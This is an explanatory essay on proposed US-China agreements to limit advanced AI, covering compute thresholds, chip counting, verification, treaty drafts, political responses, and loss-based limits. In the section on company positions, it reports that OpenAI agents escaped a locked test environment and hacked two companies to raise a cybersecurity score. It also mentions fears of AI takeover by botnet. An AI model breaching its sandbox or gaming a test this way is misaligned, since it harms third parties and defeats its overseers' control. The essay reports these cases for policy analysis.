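# Arms control for advanced AI: verification, the incentive to defect, and sabotage as an alternative

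## What would an agreement to limit advanced AI restrict?

Under an agreement to limit advanced AI, states, chiefly the United States and China, would promise not to develop AI systems beyond an agreed level and would let one another check that they had kept the promise. No such agreement exists, but research institutes, campaigners and forecasters have written several drafts. These differ on how powerful AI systems may become, how long the limits should last, and whether research should stop along with development. They borrow freely from nuclear arms control, but mostly count computation instead of warheads and missiles.

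Most of the authors fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at all of these tasks, would probably come first.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To build one, a company sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automated process then repeatedly changes the weights to improve the outputs, so engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. In pretraining, the network processes enormous datasets, mostly text, and its weights come to capture general patterns. In post-training, the company trains the same network further, for example to follow instructions or solve programming problems. When customers use the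 finished model, the company is running inference, which does not change the weights.

Developing advanced AI requires specialised chips, with thousands of them wired together in data centres for a frontier model. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. It also requires skilled people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the key research.

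The unit for measuring computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 with 24 zeros after it, and 10^25 is ten times as much. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast chips can compute.

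*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, converts chips of different makes into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard.

That figure lets one convert a limit into a number of chips and a running time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, calculated that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about twelve days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in four months would take roughly 100,000. All these figures assume that chips run at full speed, which they never quite do, so real runs take longer.

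### Why the limits start from chips

Ideally, a treaty would forbid dangerous capabilities rather than limit the compute used in training. But MIRI explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for targeting hardware in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Software is easy to copy and move across borders, and anyone who has it can change it instantly. None of this is true of chips, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. They also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic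 chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

This makes computation easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. Aguirre himself calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Algorithmic progress also keeps lowering the amount of computation that is dangerous, because better methods reach the same capability with less of it.

### Rules, an institution and a way of checking

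Koopmanschap and Barten divide agreements of this kind into their rules, the institution that applies those rules, and the technical means of checking compliance.

The *Tentative Draft*, a proposed treaty, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to report the plan, including the training code, to an international agency. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the plan would be approved. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Post-training would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training. Otherwise a company could keep improving its best existing model under the looser 10^24 limit. The agency's council could vote to allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

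These texts propose different designs for the institution. The *Tentative Draft* has an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council, including five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the later agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and can grow. Scher and colleagues reason that these two countries already hold most of the power over AI, and that a deal is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to consent.

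*Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. *Enforcement* is what the other parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Verification begins with *declared facilities*, which are data centres whose existence and chips a government has reported under the agreement. The *Tentative Draft* gives each party 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Chips that the agreement covers but nobody has declared are *hidden capacity*, and finding them is a separate task from monitoring declared chips.

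In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues think that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they put serious effort into building and installing verification equipment.

These measures are meant to guard against *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit, made to gain a lead before others can respond. How strict an agreement must be depends partly on how fast a breakout its drafters can tolerate. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running existing models so that people could keep the AI they already have. They concede that a country that decided to break the agreement might then reach superintelligence quickly, because it would already have the hardware. If states instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, the same country might need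 a decade or more to rebuild.

### The proposals and their thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors an activity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

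| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed, reported or monitored above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence or report above 10^18 |

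The entries in the last column measure different things. Scher and colleagues count the chips in a cluster, whereas Aguirre limits how fast a model may run once it is in use. His ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s is the full output of about 100,000 H100s.

Still, the limits in the first column differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same cost per operation, a run at Aguirre's limit would cost around a billion. MIRI's limit is also below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Existing law is far more lenient. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for high systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. Those laws attach duties to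 such models but do not ban them.

MIRI sets its threshold this low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. MIRI also expects methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP then would be stronger than one trained with the same amount now. It describes even this low threshold as a gamble.

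Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, since better methods could get round any cap on computing. This is the most contentious part of their draft, and they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, but narrow applications would stay legal. During the halt, which could last decades, inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because a new algorithm in one would be evidence of forbidden research.

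Aguirre's cap has a narrower purpose, to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He grants that a compute limit would probably not prevent powerful AGI unless it were quite low, and for AGI he turns to domestic law. Developers of systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality would face strict liability, in some cases personal and criminal, while systems lacking one of those properties would be treated more leniently. He also expects verification to be light, with controls built into the chips and cooperation needed from only a handful of large companies. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want inspectors to have physical access to the machines, at least at first, and want a search for every cluster already sold.

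*A Narrow Path* shares Aguirre's numbers for training and calls for 20 years without superintelligence. Countries would immediately pass their own prohibitions, then build international institutions to keep rivalry from wrecking them, and only afterwards develop powerful AI that stays under human control. Al Ramiah and colleagues put more weight on the chips, with measures that include caps on chip production, export controls and licences enforced through the chips' firmware, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's inventory. The inventory lists no measure for finding hidden facilities in either Al Ramiah's proposal or Aguirre's, which is a serious gap in an agreement between states that distrust each other.

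The fifth proposal, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't claim that it will happen. Most of the plan is a controlled increase in AI capabilities, though people often describe it as a pause. According to a contributor writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of new chips, track down the old ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can audit. They would then set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the best human minds, and those systems would spend years working on how to make anything smarter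 safe.

Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both worry about secret improvements in algorithms, but the former would ban frontier research while the latter would publish all of it. Publication would let each government see what the other's laboratories are doing and help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The drawback is that good methods would reach everyone, including anyone with undeclared chips.

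Plan A is a form of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing or pausing the development of the most capable AI systems. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests ways a government could do this without capping training. It could require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing on outside customers, or forbid them to use any model less than nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project wrote these rules for the United States alone, but thinks that most would also work in an international agreement.

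### Why have limits at all?

Scher and colleagues see the main danger as an AI that becomes able to disempower humanity permanently and has goals nobody chose. Training adjusts weights that people cannot read, so developers cannot set an AI's goals directly. Making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend is known as the alignment problem, and Scher and colleagues do not expect companies to solve it in time. They also list other dangers, including AI-assisted biological weapons, mass unemployment, and new capabilities that give states an incentive to strike first. A halt would help with those as well, so a government could sign without believing in the first danger. The AI Futures Project also warns that if a company did align its superintelligence, a tiny group of people, perhaps one person, would control it.

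Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, which they consider far more than any government should accept. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and no one has a method for checking them.

Semafor reported in 2026 that AI accelerationists, who want development to go faster, had attacked Plan A and dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. This doesn't answer Scher and colleagues, whose argument needs only a modest probability of that outcome. A critic who puts the probability at one in a hundred thousand has a much better reply, and nothing in the proposals would force that person to change their mind.

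Supporters also worry about losing the benefits of AI. The contributor at Astral Codex Ten writes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and that a long delay leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that better AI might help avert. To address this, Plan A would continue AI development, with cures for diseases arriving well before superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, people would keep today's models and narrow tools but forgo the benefits of more capable general systems, possibly for decades.

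Others would rather build defences against dangerous uses of AI, as societies do with most technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up. They argue that even if engineers could eventually secure every important computer system, AI could attack unsecured systems in the meantime.

The objection about power is harder to answer. To enforce these limits, governments would have to centralise computing, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could use these measures for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that the alternative is worse, because on the present course between one and ten individuals might control a superintelligence. Their reply works only if superintelligence is actually coming. If it isn't, the agreement would leave the monitoring in place without having prevented any such concentration of power.

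## Do the United States, China and the AI companies want an agreement?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow anything down. More than a thousand employees and some chief executives at the leading American companies now favour some control over the pace of AI development, but so far the companies have mostly promised closer inspection.

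### What the companies have asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster development, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. In a later interview, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

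A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked Washington to back international work on the technical tools and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list on the code-sharing site GitHub, has 1,134 signatures from the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about the statement, the count stood at 1,324. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence.

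Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause now. Someone who thinks a slowdown won't be needed for a long time, or ever, could sign in good conscience. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want a slowdown to be possible, but weaker evidence that they want one to happen. An employee's signature also doesn't commit the employer to anything.

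Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI itself is doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI incident. He thinks a group of agents with the same faults but more ability could have done catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

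He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would not have taught researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models can do both. He argues that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. The rest of the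 plan depends on other companies and on governments, and Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

None of this amounts to a halt. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His approach is closer to Plan A's joint, controlled increase than to MIRI's halt, except that he wants to gain time without giving up the American lead. He also wants Washington to keep its chip export controls while it negotiates.

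Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, since a slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. That suspicion applies less to the evaluators, whom Amodei wants governments to impose on every frontier company, including Anthropic.

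Competition also makes it hard for the companies to act on their good intentions. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. That is one reason the employees took their request to a government.

### What Washington answered

The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary pledge. On 29 September Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what the companies promised:

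- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though the text leaves room for laws later. Nothing on the list restricts how capable a model may become or how quickly. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

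The employees asked the government to help create a way to slow AI development, but the government asked their employers to proceed carefully. Some members of Congress want more. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the employees' statement in August and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

Trump has given several reasons for not slowing down. He has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. After the September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, has vowed not to "stifle" it, and thinks the companies can police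 themselves.

The argument from leadership is strong against limits that would bind only American companies. It is weaker against a limit that also binds China, because China could not use the pause to catch up if inspectors could verify that it was complying. The argument still has some force, because a government that expects its lead to grow would give up some of that growth even if both sides complied fully.

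Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects instead to global governance. He wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Taken at face value, this rules out anything like the International Superintelligence Agency in the *Tentative Draft*. It may not rule out a deal between two governments with no world body above them, which is roughly where Scher and colleagues would begin.

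### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The main results on AI came from the Washington summit, where the two governments set up a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November.

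The dialogue covers all AI, despite its name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, and on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The name is not evidence that the two governments are discussing how to prevent machines far smarter than people.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But the White House has not explained what would count as an incident. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even so, if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's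 power grid, a quick explanation through such a channel might prevent retaliation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts there thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the dialogue in more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The plan contains no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Still, the exchange on testing is the part most relevant to a future agreement, because two governments that want to ban dangerous models will need a common way to recognise them.

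Bessent also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. It is unclear whether the round due by November took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the trip nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentions a session or any result from one.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen's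 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on safety, but it deserves little weight because neither Bessent nor Xinhua describes anything that specific.

Even a firm promise of this kind would restrict only how armies use AI, so a country could keep it and still train any model it liked.

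The leaders did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, stating that a nuclear war must never be fought and promising that the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of which mentions AI.

### What China has said and done

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are brief, but official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on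 existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The fear behind the American proposals now appears in official Chinese writing too, although an essay in a party journal does not amount to a negotiating position.

China's actions have been more guarded. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The rules would not limit what Chinese companies may develop at home.

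### Why concern has not led to talks on limits

So far the two governments have agreed only on things that require little of them. Neither has to give up any capability to answer a telephone or to say that humans should make the decision to go to war. A limit on development would require both to give up capability from the first day. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. He thought this could build trust, but the two sides could also spend one summit after another on easy issues.

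The US government sees its lead over China as protection. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He also said that China was probably many years behind in chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improved relations between the two countries.

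The chip controls make it harder to persuade China to accept limits. Under Amodei's plan, China would coordinate on safety with a rival that was still trying to restrict its computing power, and Chinese officials could easily see the plan as an attempt to keep China in second place. The obvious trade would be looser chip controls in return for verified limits, but Bessent and Amodei both want to keep the controls. Keeping them would leave China with fewer chips to use to pull ahead if talks failed, but it also leaves the United States with less to offer.

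Another obstacle, which the employees identified in July, is that the tools for pacing AI across borders mostly do not exist yet. Amodei considers checking compliance a serious problem in any deal with authoritarian governments. Even Harack and colleagues, who think verification is feasible, expect it to take a few years of serious effort. If Washington and Beijing don't start that work until they want a limit, they will have to wait those years for a limit they can check.

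## What quantity can a limit be set on?

Inspectors can check a limit only if it applies to something they can measure. The drafters of an agreement want to limit danger, but nobody knows how to measure danger directly, so they need a stand-in. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the number of chips, how well a model predicts text, its scores on tests, and the share of AI research that AI does. The candidates that are easier to measure tend to be worse indicators of danger.

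### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for measuring the computation used in training. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. The owner of a data centre can calculate the total from the chips used and how long they ran, without learning the developer's secrets. A developer can stay under a threshold by using less compute, but usually ends up with a weaker model.

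Heim and Koessler were writing about national regulation, though, and wanted compute thresholds mainly as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They thought compute was too crude to determine by itself which restrictions a model should ultimately face. A treaty that bans all training above a compute threshold would use compute alone to make that decision.

They also advised regulators to count pretraining alone, because in 2024 fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually took only about 1% as much compute. That advice is now out of date because companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated process reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a massive shift in training methods over the preceding year and estimates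 that the new approach cuts what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. RL can therefore use a great deal of compute, and a treaty that counted only pretraining would miss all of it. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by capping post-training separately.

### Why compute thresholds erode

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes compute *C* today would take *C*/6 after one year, *C*/36 after two and *C*/216 after three. The table applies this rate to a capability that initially takes 10^27 FLOP.

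| Years later | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 17,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 460 |

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 100 megawatts. The 460 H100s in the last row draw less than half a megawatt, and a site that small is much harder to find. At this rate, just under four years of progress separate the strictest proposed ban, at 10^24 FLOP, from the loosest, at 10^27 FLOP.

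The true rate could be quite different. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, the capability in the table would still need 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they left out post-training and everything that companies keep secret, so progress at the frontier is probably faster.

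The result also complicates any ban on research. If most of the gains come from data, inspectors would have to police the work of choosing and cleaning text, which looks much more innocent than inventing an algorithm.

Compute thresholds may already have become less effective at limiting capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal is more than ten times what these models used, so it would not have stopped any of them. Their lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for licensing or reporting, would have applied to any that exceeded it.

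The lower ceiling in Scher and colleagues' agreement would have blocked any model trained with close to 10^26 FLOP. But if training methods become six times more efficient each year, the same capability would take less than 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on counting compute. Plan A would publish all algorithms on the assumption that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them, and backslashN thinks smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. The worry is reasonable, but 10^26 FLOP still takes about 10,000 H100s running for four months, which is hardly a small hoard. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

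An agreement could lower its threshold as methods improve. Anthropic has asked for something similar in domestic law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended 10^25, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. But as Heim and Koessler point out, efficient methods and cheaper chips also bring smaller developers above any fixed threshold, which makes oversight more costly. If the threshold kept falling, smaller developers would cross it even sooner.

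### Installed chips

A treaty could limit the hardware itself. The number and speed of the chips determine the most computation anyone can do in a given time, whether in one big training run or many small ones. The *Tentative Draft* limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, without reading code or understanding algorithms.

A count of chips doesn't show how they are being used. Heim and Koessler note that the same hardware can train models or run finished ones for customers. Limits on chips, like limits on training, also erode as methods improve. Converting everything to H100-equivalents corrects only for faster chips.

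Some researchers would therefore cap only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses should count. Their definition has to slow progress even when companies relabel their work to evade it, and experts have to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but would leave no compute for safety research or outside customers. They choose a narrower definition that will sometimes count harmless work as dangerous, which they consider better than missing dangerous work. Inspectors would then need to know what each job on the chips is for, so enforcing the limit would be much less simple than counting hardware.

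### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested measuring the pretrained model instead of the machines.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To test the model, researchers take text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

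loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of one, and 0.69 if it gives each a probability of one half. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both. They also measure how well the model can compress text, since text the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

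Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, had earlier found some support for this. Models of different sizes that reached the same loss performed about equally well on tests.

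Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects more transformative capabilities when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

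A treaty limit on loss has an advantage over a compute threshold because it doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. If someone finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, that model still reaches the limit.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain of the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier rate but only about seven weeks at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

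The cause of the change is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, in which case the steep fall may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the change is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

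### Kaplan's reply

Two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, along with three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from RL. His examples compare loss with a capability score called AECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets them out in full. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale.

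| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model.

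Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number through choices about training and the format of the test. Even when developers are honest, others can't compare their figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would be inside Pachocki's window and the first far outside it. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is. One way is to average over characters instead of tokens. But the companies also test on their own private code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss is falling.

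Deliberate gaming is a bigger problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make the loss look worse while doing little harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

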